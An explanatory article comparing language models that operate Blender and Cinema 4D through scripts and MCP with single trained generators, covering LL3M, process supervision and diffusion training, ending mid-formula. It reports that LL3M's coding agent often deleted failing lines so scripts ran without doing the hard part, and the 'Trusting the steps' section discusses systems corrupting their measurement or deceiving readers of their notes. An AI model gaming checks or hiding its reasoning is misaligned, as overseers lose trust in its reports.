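# Language models that operate expert software such as Blender, compared with single generators: inspection, repair and the cost of change

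## How a language model operates Blender, and how a single generator differs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text. They can operate many professional programs for 3D modelling, drawing, engineering and mathematics because those programs accept written commands. A model that writes the right commands can therefore make a 3D object without being trained to produce 3D shapes directly. In this arrangement, called a tool-driven pipeline, a driving model decides which operations to carry out, existing software carries them out, and a loop returns results and error messages to the model.

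The alternative is a single generator, or monolithic generator, a trained network that turns a request directly into the finished image, video or 3D object. Supporters of the pipeline argue that people can read what it did, step in when a run fails, and change its behaviour without retraining. Supporters of the generator reply that a network trained on finished work can learn shapes and surfaces that nobody knows how to write as commands. Some studios use both. Much of the research on pipelines uses Blender, which is free and almost completely scriptable.

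### Blender and its Python interface

Blender is an open-source program for making 3D images, animation and film. Its users include independent game developers, architects and film producers, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Creative Work* (2026). An artist usually works in it by hand, adding a shape, moving its corners, giving it a surface, and placing lights and a camera. The artist then renders the scene, which means the program computes the picture the camera would take.

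Scripts written in the programming language Python can also access nearly all of this. The Python interface long predates language models, and the Blender Foundation, which leads the software's development, describes it as a way for developers and artists to extend Blender for their own workflows. Scripts reach the interface through a module called `bpy` and mostly use three parts of it: `bpy.data` holds the contents of the open file, `bpy.ops` holds the actions behind the menus and buttons, and `bpy.context` holds the current selection and the active object.

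A script can read and change the things an artist sees on screen in Blender. An object is anything with a place in the scene, such as a mesh (a surface made of flat polygons), a light or a camera. A material sets how a surface responds to light. A camera has a position, a direction and a focal length. A modifier is an operation that Blender recalculates on top of a mesh without changing the mesh itself. For example, Subdivision Surface splits each polygon into smaller ones to smooth a shape, and Solidify gives thickness to a thin sheet.

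A model may not read everything it has access to. Blender's developers used a language model to look for needlessly detailed objects in a demonstration scene of a classroom. An alphabet with 20,000 polygons and a coat with 37,000 stood out. The first analysis had counted only the modifiers that affect the working view, so its figure for the coat left out a Solidify modifier that doubles the polygon count.

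Blender saves a scene in its native `.blend` format, which keeps it editable. The coat remains a mesh with two modifiers and their settings, so an artist can still turn the subdivision down a year later. The file also keeps names, materials, lights, cameras and the links between them. It does not record the order in which somebody did things, because Blender discards its undo history when it closes. Anyone who wants to know how the scene was made needs the script or some other log.

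### One run, from request to saved file

Suppose a user asks for a simple desk lamp. The driving model first makes a plan, which may be only a few lines: a round base 0.03 m high, a stem 0.40 m long standing on it, and a drum-shaped shade 0.15 m high on top. It then turns the plan into a script that builds the lamp when Blender runs it.

```python
import bpy
bpy.data.objects.remove(bpy.data.objects["Cube"])  # a new Blender file contains a cube
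parts = [("Base",  0.09, 0.03, 0.015),             # name, radius, height, z of centre (m)
         ("Stem",  0.01, 0.40, 0.230),
         ("Shade", 0.12, 0.15, 0.545)]
for name, radius, height, z in parts:
    bpy.ops.mesh.primitive_cylinder_add(radius=radius, depth=height, location=(0, 0, z))
    bpy.context.object.name = name
bpy.ops.wm.save_as_mainfile(filepath="/tmp/lamp.blend")
```

The loop adds one cylinder for each row of the list. Blender places a cylinder by its centre, so the last number in each row is the height of the part's centre above the table.

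This script can fail in two ways. The first is a fault that the software reports. Some artists have changed their settings so that a new file opens empty. On their machines, the second line stops the script with a `KeyError` because there is no object named "Cube" to remove. The error message identifies the missing key and the line. The loop passes the message back to the model, which can drop the line and try again.

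On a standard installation the script runs to the end without an error, but the lamp's shade floats 0.04 m above the stem. The base extends from 0 to 0.03 m, and the stem, centred at 0.230 m, extends from 0.03 to 0.43 m. The shade is centred at 0.545 m, so its lower edge is at 0.545 − 0.075 = 0.47 m. To rest on the stem, it needs its centre at 0.43 + 0.075 = 0.505 m. This is a silent fault, meaning that Blender gives no warning of it, since plenty of scenes contain objects that hang in the air.

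The usual check is to render an image and return it to the model, if the model accepts images. Here that check could miss the gap. Blender's default camera stands about 10 m away and 5 m up and looks down on the lamp at roughly 24 degrees, so the near rim of the shade hides the gap completely. A second render from the side would show it.

After looking at the picture, the model revises and reruns the script or issues another command, and the cycle repeats until the model or the user stops it. The run ends with a saved native file, a rendered image or both. It also leaves an action record if someone has stored the tool calls, scripts, errors and intermediate pictures in order.

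In practice, users often give the model much less detail than a list of dimensions. In *Using Blender with coding agents on macOS*, Willison (2026) asked OpenAI's Codex, a model that writes and runs programs on the user's computer, to render a pelican riding a bicycle. He made two follow-up requests, one for a background and "a lot of flair", and the other to make it "a whole lot better". The result was a pelican in a boater hat on a seaside boardwalk, with bunting, beach huts and a small sailboat. Neither request specified which object to change or how, so the model had to choose those details itself. Willison thinks current models have become very good at using Blender, and notes that they can produce `.blend` files that a person can continue editing.

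### Three ways in

The pelican was made through the command line. A coding agent saves the script as a file and starts Blender with a command such as `blender --background --python lamp.py`. Blender runs the script without opening a window, prints any messages as text and quits. This suits long jobs. It also suits repeated ones, because the script stays on disk and anyone can run it again later or on many machines. Unless the caller adds the `--python-exit-code` option, Blender returns the exit code for success even if the script crashes. An agent that checks the exit code but ignores the printed text will then miss the error.

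A second method uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to control a Blender session that is already open. MCP is a common standard by which a program offers its functions to a language model as tools. The model issues a tool call, a structured request that another program carries out and answers. *MCP server for controlling Blender via AI assistants*, the PyPI package page of one community project, describes the steps. The user types a request to Claude, and Claude calls a tool. A small server program passes the call over a local network connection to an add-on inside Blender. The add-on executes the call, and the result returns by the same route.

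Some tools do one narrow thing, such as listing the objects in a scene or assigning a material. Others run any Python code the model writes. Glama's *blender-lab-mcp-client* describes 27 tools for scene inspection, object manipulation, materials, rendering, history and Python execution. A tool that runs any Python code lets the model use everything in `bpy`, including operations that can do damage. Blender's developers warn that their own MCP server runs model-written code with no guard against deleting a user's data or sending it elsewhere, and they recommend using a virtual machine or a computer that holds nothing sensitive. A command-line coding agent poses much the same danger unless its user restricts what it can access.

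The open session gives the user some control in return. Anthropic's *Using the Blender Connector in Claude* explains that the model works on the scene in memory, and nothing reaches the disk until the user saves. The user can ask to see the code before it runs. The user also watches the scene change and can take over by hand at any point, which is harder when Blender runs in the background.

The remaining option is to have the model use Blender as a person does. It receives a screenshot, responds with a mouse movement, a click or a keystroke, and then receives the next screenshot. The main advantage of this method is that it works with software that has no scripting interface, but it suits Blender poorly. Blender draws its own buttons and menus, so the operating system cannot give the model a list of them, and the model has to find each one in the screenshot. The same key can also do different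 things depending on which panel the pointer is over. Adding the lamp's shade takes one line of Python, but by hand the model has to open a menu, choose a shape and type several numbers, and it can make a mistake at each step. The log of such a run is a list of screen positions, which is hard to interpret without the screenshots.

### What goes into a single generator and what comes out

A single generator takes a written description, one or more pictures, or both, usually with a random number that makes each attempt different. It returns a finished image, video clip or, for 3D, mesh with pictures wrapped around it to supply the colours. Two commercial examples mentioned in Creative Bloq's *Cinema 4D is coming to iPad* are Autodesk's Wonder 3D, which accepts text or an image, and HY 3D from the Chinese company Tencent. Asked for a desk lamp, such a system returns a surface made of thousands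 of small polygons, which may well look more like a lamp than three stacked cylinders do. But the file normally has no stem length that somebody could change from 0.40 m to 0.50 m, and no list of operations, because the network never performed any that a modeller would recognise. An artist can still edit the mesh in ordinary software. Maxon, a German maker of 3D software that has agreed to build HY 3D into its products, describes a workflow in which the artist generates the object, refines it in a sculpting program, then textures, lights and renders it.

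### Inspecting and recovering

Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about what happens after a bad result. Inspecting a run means finding out what the system did and where it went wrong, and recovering means reaching a good result while keeping the work that was sound.

For the lamp, inspection means tracing the gap between the shade and the stem to the number 0.545 in the shade's row. Measuring the gap is only the first step, since anybody can do that on a generated mesh too. Recovery means getting a shade that meets the stem while keeping the original base and stem. A user who discards the whole lamp and gets a good one on the fifth attempt has not recovered in this sense, because they also discarded the sound parts.

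Knowing what caused a fault is separate from being able to fix it easily. A technician may find the exact line that spoiled a six-hour run and still have to repeat all six hours because nobody saved a checkpoint, a state of the work to which a person or model can return. An artist may open a generated lamp, select the shade and drag it down four centimetres without knowing why it was floating. Readable scripts alone do not establish that recovery will take less work, so the pipeline's supporters need to show that it does in practice.

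### From research systems to commercial products

Researchers built the loop first. In October 2023 Chunyi Sun and colleagues presented 3D-GPT, which divided the work among three language-model roles. One chose functions from a library of ready-made modelling procedures, one added visual detail missing from the request, and one set the parameters and wrote the Python code for Blender. SceneCraft, which Ziniu Hu and colleagues published in March 2024, planned a scene as a set of spatial relations between objects, turned the relations into a script, and revised the script using feedback on the render from a model that accepts images. BlenderAlchemy, which Ian Huang, Guandao Yang and Leonidas Guibas presented in April 2024, started from an existing Blender scene, proposed many edits to the code behind its materials or lighting, and used a vision model to pick the render closest to the user's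 intention. In LL3M, a 2025 system, several model agents write Blender code together.

Each of these research programs connected the model to the software in its own way. Anthropic's release of MCP in November 2024 gave developers a standard connection, and hobbyists soon applied it to Blender. Hackaday's *MCP Blender Addon Lets AI Take The Wheel And Wield The Tools* (May 2025) described the community project BlenderMCP. Its demonstrations included a beach assembled from a public library of 3D objects and a cabin in the woods built from scratch to match a reference picture. The project worked with Claude or the code editor Cursor. Users could also connect it to a model running on their own computer, though such a model would be less capable. The project is now called mcp-for-blender, according to PyPI's *blender-mcp is now mcp-for-blender*.

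The official version took about a year longer. When the Blender Foundation opened Blender Lab, its programme for experimental features, in November 2025, control by language models was only a possible future project (Thacker, 2025, *Blender Foundation launches the Blender Lab*). By the end of April 2026 the Lab had an MCP server ready for Blender 5.1. On 28 April Anthropic announced it as part of Claude for Creative Work, a set of connectors between Claude and creative software. Because the Blender connector uses MCP, other companies' models can use it too. People use the word "connector" loosely. The connectors for Blender and for Autodesk Fusion, an engineering design program, let the model change a user's work, whereas the one for the music program Ableton Live only draws on the official manuals to answer questions.

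The launch, which coincided with Anthropic becoming a corporate patron of Blender at €240,000 a year, caused a row. Thacker (2026), in *AI developer Anthropic becomes Blender's latest Corporate Patron*, found users sharply divided, with some vowing never to donate again. On 1 May the foundation's chairman apologised for not consulting more widely and converted the patronage into a single donation. Siddi (2026), in *Upcoming Blender Development Fund and AI Policies*, wrote that Blender contained no generative AI and that the foundation had no plans to integrate any. The MCP server fits that position because it is a separate download, and Blender itself ships with no means of connecting to a language model.

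Maxon went further with Cinema 4D, a commercial rival to Blender. On 30 September 2026 it announced an MCP server for the program (Maxon, 2026). The server is built into version 2026.4 and is off until the user enables it (Stout, *Cinema 4D MCP server*). The user chooses which of 15 groups of tools the assistant may use, with a separate control for running Python. Each batch of changes appears in the undo history, and the program logs the commands on the user's machine. Objects, materials, cameras and lights all stay editable (Beier, 2026, *Cinema 4D Built-In MCP Server Enables Native AI Tools*). Maxon makes the case for the pipeline in its marketing, where it contrasts the server with "generating an image from a black box".

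Less than two months later, Maxon was selling both approaches. In late November it introduced "agentic licences", which let an AI agent run its own copy of Cinema 4D with no window open, separately from the artist's copy. The licences launched at $49 per month (Cross, 2026, *Cinema 4D Agentic License Launches at $49 Per Month*). The same launch added AI generation to Cinema 4D and to Maxon's sculpting program ZBrush, and artists can turn it off (Foley, 2026, *Every 3D artist should have an AI assistant, Maxon says*).

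## The case for operating software people already use

Companies such as Maxon promote the tool-driven pipeline for its openness, which covers several claims. Supporters say that the result has named parts and adjustable parameters, that an edit leaves the rest of the work alone, and that the software keeps track of the work so the model doesn't have to. They add that experts can take over in a program they know, and that a general-purpose model can do all this without special training data. These claims are about convenience. If they hold, people get usable work with less effort. Other writers recommend similar systems for safety. They want people to be able to check each step an AI system takes, because a system trained only on its results may learn to produce results that merely look good.

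In *Towards AI-Driven 3D Creation at the Speed of Thought*, a talk at the graphics conference SIGGRAPH, BlenderAlchemy researcher Ian Huang (2025) argued that creative tools contain valuable knowledge, which AI should learn to use rather than replace. For example, Blender's Subdivision Surface modifier smooths a mesh by a method that Edwin Catmull and Jim Clark published in 1978. A language model operating Blender can add the modifier without learning how to smooth a mesh itself.

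### What existing software adds to the result

A script can give the parts of an object names and adjustable dimensions, as it did for the desk lamp. *LL3M* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows a ceiling lamp in which one connector is the "parent" of a shade and a bulb, so that moving the connector moves both. In its other examples, the user can change the height of a hat's crown by editing a number and choose the direction of a chair's stripes from a drop-down menu. Blender does not require scripts to name or group parts sensibly, though. The model arranged the ceiling lamp's parts this way because it was asked to.

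Named parts let a user change one thing and keep the rest. Someone who wants a taller lamp can lengthen the stem and move the shade up, whereas a single generator that starts again from a revised request may return a different lamp. But the software doesn't keep edits local by itself, so the result also depends on the developers' instructions to the model. *From Idea to Co-Creation* (2026) describes a Blender agent whose instructions forbid it to clear the scene or delete any object. If an object with the intended name already exists, the agent must modify it instead of making another. To take something out of view, the agent must move it 1,000 units along the x-axis (a kilometre at Blender's default scale). These rules protect earlier work, but they also leave discarded parts in the file.

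Language models have limited room for the text of a long job, known as the context, and may lose track of details in it. Blender stores the current scene separately, so the model can look up the height of a stem it made two hours earlier. Yang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *CLI-Anything*, argue that software for AI agents should always hold its state in a form the agents can name, save and inspect. Their system wraps existing programs in written commands that return structured answers, so the model can request a list of objects after a change. A model working from screenshots has to judge from the image whether its click had any effect.

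Yang and colleagues have the model work mainly on a text description of the scene, because Blender's native `.blend` file is binary and two versions of it are hard for a model to compare. The system checks the description, turns it into a `bpy` script and has Blender render the result. It also keeps a history, with snapshots for undo and redo. The description can hold only what its designers included. It supports eight of the several dozen types of modifier in Blender.

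Yang and colleagues limit their claim to programs with an internal structure that other software can access from outside. Blender provides this access through its Python API, `bpy`. The card game Slay the Spire II did not, so they had to write an extension that runs inside the game and reports which of 15 kinds of decision the player faces. Where nobody can write such an extension, they accept that the model may have to work from the screen.

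Existing software also lets the user take over from the model. Anthropic suggests that a user describe a room or a piece of furniture to Claude, then open the result in SketchUp, a program popular with architects, and refine it there. An architect who has used SketchUp for ten years can move a doorway without learning anything about language models. With a new AI product that had its own editor, the architect would have to learn that editor first.

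The claim about training data mainly contrasts this approach with single generators. Lu and colleagues point out that most 3D generators must either learn from a large collection of 3D shapes or run a compute-heavy optimisation for each object. A general model can already write Python, and Huang reports ways to improve its work in Blender without fine-tuning, such as letting it make more attempts and using a checker to guide them. Special data can still help. *BlenderFORGE* (2026) constructs training data and rewards to make an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, better at editing Blender scenes. This suggests that a general model is a good enough starting point but that some developers want better performance.

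### A poster with editable text

Willison (2026) made several of these claims about 2D pictures in *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*, an essay of 28 November. He asked Google's Gemini 4 Neon for a 1970s-style poster about the recovery of the kākāpō, a flightless nocturnal parrot from New Zealand. He wanted it in SVG, a text format that describes a picture as shapes, colours and lettering. The model looked up the facts first. Willison checked the poster's figures, including the rise from 51 living birds to 325, and found them all correct.

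To get there, Willison first asked for a more realistic bird, especially the face. He then noticed that some lettering did not fit inside its rounded box, so he sent the model a picture of the fault and told it to fix it. He sent two more pictures of other places that needed the same fix. He had to send the pictures because he was working in Google's AI Studio, which does not render SVG files, so the model had no rendered image of its drawing.

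An SVG file remains valid when lettering spills out of its box, so the mistake triggers no error. The model was not shown the rendered poster, and Willison had to tell it what was wrong. The episode supports the claim about local edits, because he could point to one box and keep the rest of the poster. It also suggests that writing a picture as code does little to help a model notice its own visual mistakes.

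Willison's main point is that everything on the poster is editable. A person can retype the words in the file or move elements around in a drawing program such as Inkscape or Adobe Illustrator. Image models such as Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's ChatGPT Images return a flat picture, so a user can't select one element and move it directly. These models also draw letters as shapes, without a real font to keep them consistent, and zooming in can reveal odd glitches. Willison grants that they have become competent at changing an existing image while preserving its details, and that a user can draw on the image to mark what should change.

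He thinks dedicated image models are still useful for photorealistic pictures. He prefers code for diagrams, posters, interface components and game assets, many of which people expect to revise. He bases this preference on his own experience, and he did not give the kākāpō request to an image model for comparison.

Willison also writes in the essay that he used to consider Anthropic's lack of an image generator a serious gap, since Google and OpenAI both had one. He changed his mind when text models became able to do visual design by writing code. He calls this a variant of the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's argument that general methods which exploit more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. In Willison's version, the language model is the general method and the image generator is the specialised one.

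### How LL3M builds an object

Lu and colleagues at the University of Chicago also designed LL3M to work through code, but gave the model visual feedback, which Willison's lacked. LL3M divides the work among six agents, programs that each have one role in a shared conversation and usually use a language model.

| Agent | Task | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Splits the request into subtasks | GPT-4o |
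| Retrieval | Looks up and summarises Blender's documentation | GPT-4o |
| Coding | Writes and runs the Blender script | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Critic | Finds visual faults and proposes fixes | GPT-4o, with Gemini 2.0 Flash examining the pictures |
| Verification | Checks whether the fixes worked | GPT-4o, with Gemini 2.0 Flash examining the pictures |
| User | Passes on the user's instructions | None |

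A controller program decides whose turn it is and gives every agent the full conversation. The work then goes through three phases: initial creation, automatic refinement and refinement by the user.

In the initial phase, the planner might split a chair into legs, a backrest and a seat. For each subtask *Tᵢ*, the retrieval agent searches the documentation and writes a summary *Rᵢ*. The coding agent then writes and runs code *Cᵢ*, which Lu and colleagues express as

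*Cᵢ* = *A*(*Tᵢ*, *Rᵢ*, {*C₁*, …, *Cᵢ₋₁*}),

where *A* stands for the coding agent. The final term is the code for the parts that already exist. It lets the agent place a backrest with the dimensions of the legs in front of it.

The documentation comes from a database called BlenderRAG, named after retrieval-augmented generation, which means looking up relevant text and adding it to a model's input. Lu and colleagues filled it with 1,729 pages of official documentation for Blender 4.4. When a script fails, the retrieval agent uses the error message to search the database, and the coding agent tries again until the script runs. In one example, Blender could not find a material setting called "Specular", and the documentation showed that Blender 4 had renamed it "Specular IOR Level". When a new version of Blender appears, a developer can add its documentation to the database without changing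 the language models.

A script that runs may still produce a chair whose legs do not touch the seat. Automatic refinement looks for such faults. The critic renders the object from five angles and prompts Gemini to list visual problems with a fix for each, such as moving the legs up. The coding agent uses this list to edit the existing script. The verification agent compares the new renders with the old ones and checks each point on the list. With a fire hydrant, the coding agent addressed two of three criticisms on its first attempt, and the verification agent sent the third back.

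The user can then ask for changes in ordinary language, such as adding lemons to a tree. The coding agent updates the script and the verification agent checks the result, and this repeats with each new request until the user ends the session. The user can also bypass the agents and change a number in the code or a setting in Blender. At the end, the user has the object and the script that made it.

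### What the LL3M experiments measured

Lu and colleagues tested the documentation database by building 17 objects, including a hat, a lamp and a windmill, with and without the agent that retrieves from it. GPT-4o counted the different complex operations in each script, such as building a mesh point by point rather than adding a ready-made sphere. The scripts averaged 5.86 complex operations with retrieval and 1.20 without it. With retrieval, the average number of errors per object also fell by 26%, from 3.29 to 2.43.

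In the results for 16 individual objects, the database reduced errors for nine, made no difference for four and increased them for three. The lamp, which went from five errors to none, accounts for more than a third of the net reduction in errors. However, the counts may understate the benefit. Without the database, the coding agent often removed an error by deleting the line that caused it, so a script could run without errors because it no longer attempted the difficult part. More complex operations do not guarantee a better object, and the experiment did not score the objects themselves.

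Lu and colleagues also found that, over 33 objects, initial creation took about 4 minutes and automatic refinement about 6. Each later instruction took about 38 seconds. About 59% of the edits shown in the paper needed only one instruction, and the others needed three or four follow-ups, which would add roughly two minutes. The edits were much quicker than a new ten-minute run, but the team chose which examples to show, so the 59% may not hold for ordinary use.

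Edits that depended on position were harder. In one session, a user created a cartoon character, gave it a wig and glasses, and had it sit down to eat an ice cream. This took five main requests and 13 corrections. The wig was too big, and the glasses needed a quarter turn and two moves before they sat in front of the eyes. At 38 seconds each, the 17 instructions after the first would take nearly 11 minutes, about as long as making a new object. The user also had to spot faults the critic missed and, in most cases, name the axis for a move or turn. That requires some knowledge of 3D software, even though the instructions are in plain English.

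The rest of the case for LL3M consists of examples. Lu and colleagues compared its objects with those of BlenderMCP, in which a single model does all the work, and judged LL3M's more detailed and plausible, but they gave no ratings. Other pictures show what each agent adds and how an edit leaves other parts alone, though they did not measure how much those parts changed. One picture shows a failure in which a watering can's handle was still detached after automatic refinement.

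To show how easy the code is to follow, Lu and colleagues print part of a script that makes a piano keyboard. It has comments and clear variable names, and they call it notably easy to interpret. It also contains a mistake that they do not mention. The script places the black keys according to a pattern of 12 entries, one for each semitone in an octave, but it moves through the pattern one white key at a time, and an octave has only seven white keys. It therefore makes 15 black keys among 36 white ones, where a real keyboard of that width has 25. Blender gives no warning. A reader who knows pianos can find the cause in the script and correct it with two small edits, as supporters promise, but the mistake still appeared in the published example.

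### Adding a module instead of retraining a model

The argument that outside tools save retraining is older than LL3M. Karpas, Abend and colleagues at AI21 Labs made it in *MRKL Systems* (2022), where MRKL stands for Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language. They described a problem they called model explosion. Fine-tuning a language model for one task makes it better at that task but less versatile, and a company cannot practically run a separate large model for every task. It could train one model on a hundred tasks together, but to add another it would have to train on the whole set again, because a network that trains only on the new task tends to lose its old skills. Karpas and colleagues considered this too expensive to do repeatedly.

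"MRKL Systems" proposed a collection of modules with a router, a small trained network that sends each request to the right one. A module could be a calculator, a currency converter, a company database or another language model. Adding a module leaves the others unchanged, and only the router needs more training. The system can also cite a module as the reason for an answer, such as the calculator for a sum.

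The experiments covered only arithmetic. A model with 7 billion parameters learned to pick out the numbers and the operation in a question and pass them to a calculator. After training on single-digit additions, it got every nine-digit addition right. GPT-3, without a calculator, got 9% of five-digit additions right. Since the calculator made no mistakes, every error came from passing it the wrong numbers or operation. A model trained on numerals got about 16% right when the questions spelled the numbers out in words. One trained on single operations got 1% right when it had to add a number to the product of two others.

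The floating lampshade was the same kind of error. The model chose the shade's height, so the fact that Blender put it there only partly explains the gap.

Karpas and colleagues argued that this approach would reduce retraining, but they did not measure the reduction. Their case is now stronger in one respect, because a driving model connected through MCP reads a description of each tool when it starts a job and can often call a new one without training.

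In 2025, Sebastian Müller proposed an extreme version of this idea called infinite tool use, in which a language model produces only tool calls, even when it talks to a user. It could still answer quickly by typing a reply into a tool and sending it. Müller objected that ordinary text generation only runs forwards, so a mistake stays in both the answer and the model's context. People don't write straight through, and he described jumping between the introduction, the conclusion and some half-finished notes while writing his own article, abandoning parts along the way. A model with a text editor could do the same, and could drop a draft from its context once it had replaced it.

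For 3D work, Müller imagined a model that writes code to build an object, rotates the object to look at it, keeps notes in a file and revises the code. The object could then be far larger than the model's context, because the files would hold it. A network that generates an object directly, small volume by small volume, needs more context as the object grows. Müller wanted to pair such tools with models that have a limited memory and therefore use the same amount of compute at every step. He offered no experiments and called the proposal very speculative. One of his biggest doubts was whether a model trained on fairly long jobs would cope with unlimited ones.

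*To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues at Apple, 2025) proves that a model with a fixed memory must eventually fail at tasks whose range of answers keeps growing, such as adding longer and longer numbers. Such a model has a finite number of internal states, so it can reliably produce only so many different answers. If covering a share α of the cases takes an ever larger set of answers as the task gets harder, then beyond some level of difficulty the model's error rate is at least 1 − α. Reasoning at length before answering does not help, and neither does a single tool call, but repeated tool calls do, because the model can store intermediate results outside itself. In one experiment, a model trained to use an external memory to add numbers of up to five digits could then add numbers of 1,000 digits.

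This supports Müller's view of memory. It gives less support to the claim that a model needs no special data, because Malach and colleagues trained their model on examples of tool use constructed for each task.

### Trusting the steps

A system can make editing easy and still be unsafe, as the Blender developers' warning about model-written code shows. The safety argument for pipelines comes from separate research, which began with questions about how people should train and supervise AI.

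*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by the research organisation Ought, describes a spectrum of systems. At one end, training adjusts every part of a system to improve its final results. At the other, the system follows steps that people understand, and people judge each step by whether it is the right thing to do. Ought gives the James Webb Space Telescope as an example of trust in a process, because engineers expected it to work from understanding its parts and deployment plan, without having seen similar telescopes succeed.

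Ought favoured process-based supervision for two reasons. First, for some important questions, such as the effects of a policy over decades, developers cannot collect enough results to train on. Second, a capable system that aims for a high score may find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the work. Ought called process-based supervision "safety by construction" because a system made of parts with understood roles would have less opportunity to corrupt the measurement. According to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, the writer Holden Karnofsky, who also discussed the approach, got it mainly from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Since 2025 the approach has also been called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

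Dividing a system into parts doesn't by itself make it understandable. Ought gave the example of MuZero, a system that plays Go and chess and has a component that looks like a model of the game. All of MuZero's components were trained together to win, so this one need not represent the game in a way that a person would recognise. Blender is different, because training the model that operates it doesn't change what the Solidify modifier does. But developers can still train that model on results. *BlenderFORGE* does this with rewards, and assesses success from rendered views, scene data and geometry. Each operation is understandable, but the model may have learned to choose it because it scores well. This puts the pipeline in the middle of Ought's spectrum, where Ought expected most systems to end up. Ought also conceded that training everything together can almost always improve any single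 score.

In 2023 Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a related approach called role architectures. Some models propose plans, others evaluate them, people choose one, and models carry it out in small steps that people can review. Each model has a limited task, with set inputs and a set range of actions. Drexler assumed that models would usually do roughly what people want but occasionally go badly wrong, so he wanted the stakes of any one step to be low enough for the system to survive a serious mistake.

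Drexler argued that dividing this work into roles takes little extra effort, even if one capable model seems able to do it all alone, because the same model can fill every role, often with only a change of instructions. He also thought that people need to understand a plan more than the thinking behind it. In Blender, a person can check that a script deletes no files without knowing why the model chose a cylinder.

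Lu and colleagues divided LL3M's work among a planner, coder, critic and verifier to get better objects. This resembles a role architecture, but no person approves the code before Blender runs it. The critic and verifier also rely on the same vision model, so both may miss the same fault.

Ought and Drexler expected people to design a process that others could follow. Müller suggested that hard training tasks would make models work legibly without such design. He reasoned that a difficult enough task uses all of a model's capacity, including the notes and files in which it does its work. Deceiving whoever reads those notes would take extra capacity, so a model already at its limit would keep them clear and honest. This conjecture does not cover tasks that leave the model with capacity to spare, and notes that are clear to the model may be obscure to a person.

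Research on written reasoning gives little support to the idea that difficulty alone makes models write clearly. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner and Chen, 2024) found that training a model only to get school mathematics right could make its solutions harder to check. Training for clarity can reduce accuracy, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes avoiding this loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check. The second model would be less necessary if hard problems were enough to make the first write clearly.

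School mathematics may be too easy to push a model to its limit. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) used harder questions from mathematics competitions, graduate science and law-school entrance tests. The study cut off 84,396 pieces of reasoning by 12 models at various points and had weaker models finish them. Reasoning from the more accurate models tended to help slightly less, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th out of 12 for usefulness. There were exceptions, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, which was among both the most accurate and the most useful. None of these studies examined tool calls, so they don't show whether hard tasks would lead a model to write clearer Blender scripts.

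## The case for training one generator to do the whole job

To build a single generator, developers train a network on a very large number of finished pictures or 3D objects so that it produces more like them, and adjust it according to how good its results look. They don't have to list the steps used to make each one, so the network can learn things like how ivy climbs a wall or how light passes through skin.

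### How an image generator makes a picture

Many image generators work by diffusion. As *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) explains, developers gradually add random noise to images and train a network to reverse the process. The trained network can then start from pure noise and produce a new picture. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example from Alibaba's Qwen team, a model that both makes and edits pictures.

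The team collected photographs, illustrations, posters and slides, with written descriptions. Eight filters removed unsuitable material, including broken files, duplicates and pictures that did not match their descriptions. Training started with images 256 pixels wide and rose to 2,048. The longest stage had 700,000 steps of at least 16,000 examples each, or more than 11 billion examples counting repeats. One in ten of these was an edit, with a starting picture, an instruction and the desired result, and the share rose to three in ten in later stages.

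A picture of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels contains about 12.6 million colour values. To save computing power, a network called a variational autoencoder first shrinks each side by a factor of 16. This leaves a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 numbers in each, about a twelfth as many numbers as in the original. The compression loses some detail, which matters for small lettering, so the team trained the autoencoder on documents and posters as well as ordinary pictures. It still rebuilt text-heavy images less accurately than the autoencoder in the previous Qwen-Image, which shrank each side only eightfold. The new autoencoder scored 32.8 decibels on a standard measure of similarity, compared with 36.6 for the previous one.

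A language model called the prompt enhancer expands the user's request into a detailed description. Another model, Qwen3-VL, converts the description into numbers that guide the main network. The main network starts with a compressed grid of random noise and removes some of the noise in each of 40 steps. The autoencoder then turns the grid into pixels. Zhao and colleagues also trained a faster version to imitate this process in four steps, and judged its pictures comparable to the original's.

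The team then trained the model further using scores for finished pictures, which made high-scoring results more likely. Other networks, trained on human preferences, scored each picture for beauty, realistic faces and how well it matched the request. For edits, they scored whether the model had followed the instruction and left everything else alone.

Other generators build a picture from tokens, which are entries from a fixed list. The network predicts each token from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts text, and a decoder turns the full sequence into pixels. OpenAI's first DALL·E worked this way. OpenAI's gpt-image-1 and Google's original Nano Banana do too, according to the programmer Max Woolf (quoted in Willison, 2026). Nano Banana uses 1,290 tokens for each picture.

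### How a 3D generator makes a mesh

*Native and Compact Structured Latents for 3D Generation* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents TRELLIS.2, a Microsoft system that turns one picture into a mesh with colours and materials. The team trained it on about 800,000 3D objects, along with pictures of each object that they rendered in Blender from 16 viewpoints with varied lighting and lenses. The generator learned from these pictures but does not use Blender when it makes an object.

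TRELLIS.2 divides the space around an object into small cubes (voxels) and keeps only those that the surface passes through. Each remaining voxel stores a point that helps define the surface, a record of which voxel edges the surface crosses, and a number that controls how to split the local patch into triangles. It also stores six numbers for the material: three for colour and one each for metallic appearance, roughness and opacity. A grid with 1,024 voxels on each side has more than a billion positions. TRELLIS.2 drops the empty ones and compresses the rest, so it can represent a whole object with about 9,600 tokens.

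Three networks then work in turn. The first decides which parts of the grid the object occupies, the second fills in the detailed shape, and the third adds the material. All three learn by flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. Let *x*₀ stand for the compressed data of a real object and *ε* for random noise of the same size. A number *t* between 0 and 1 sets how much noise to mix in:

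*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *tε*.

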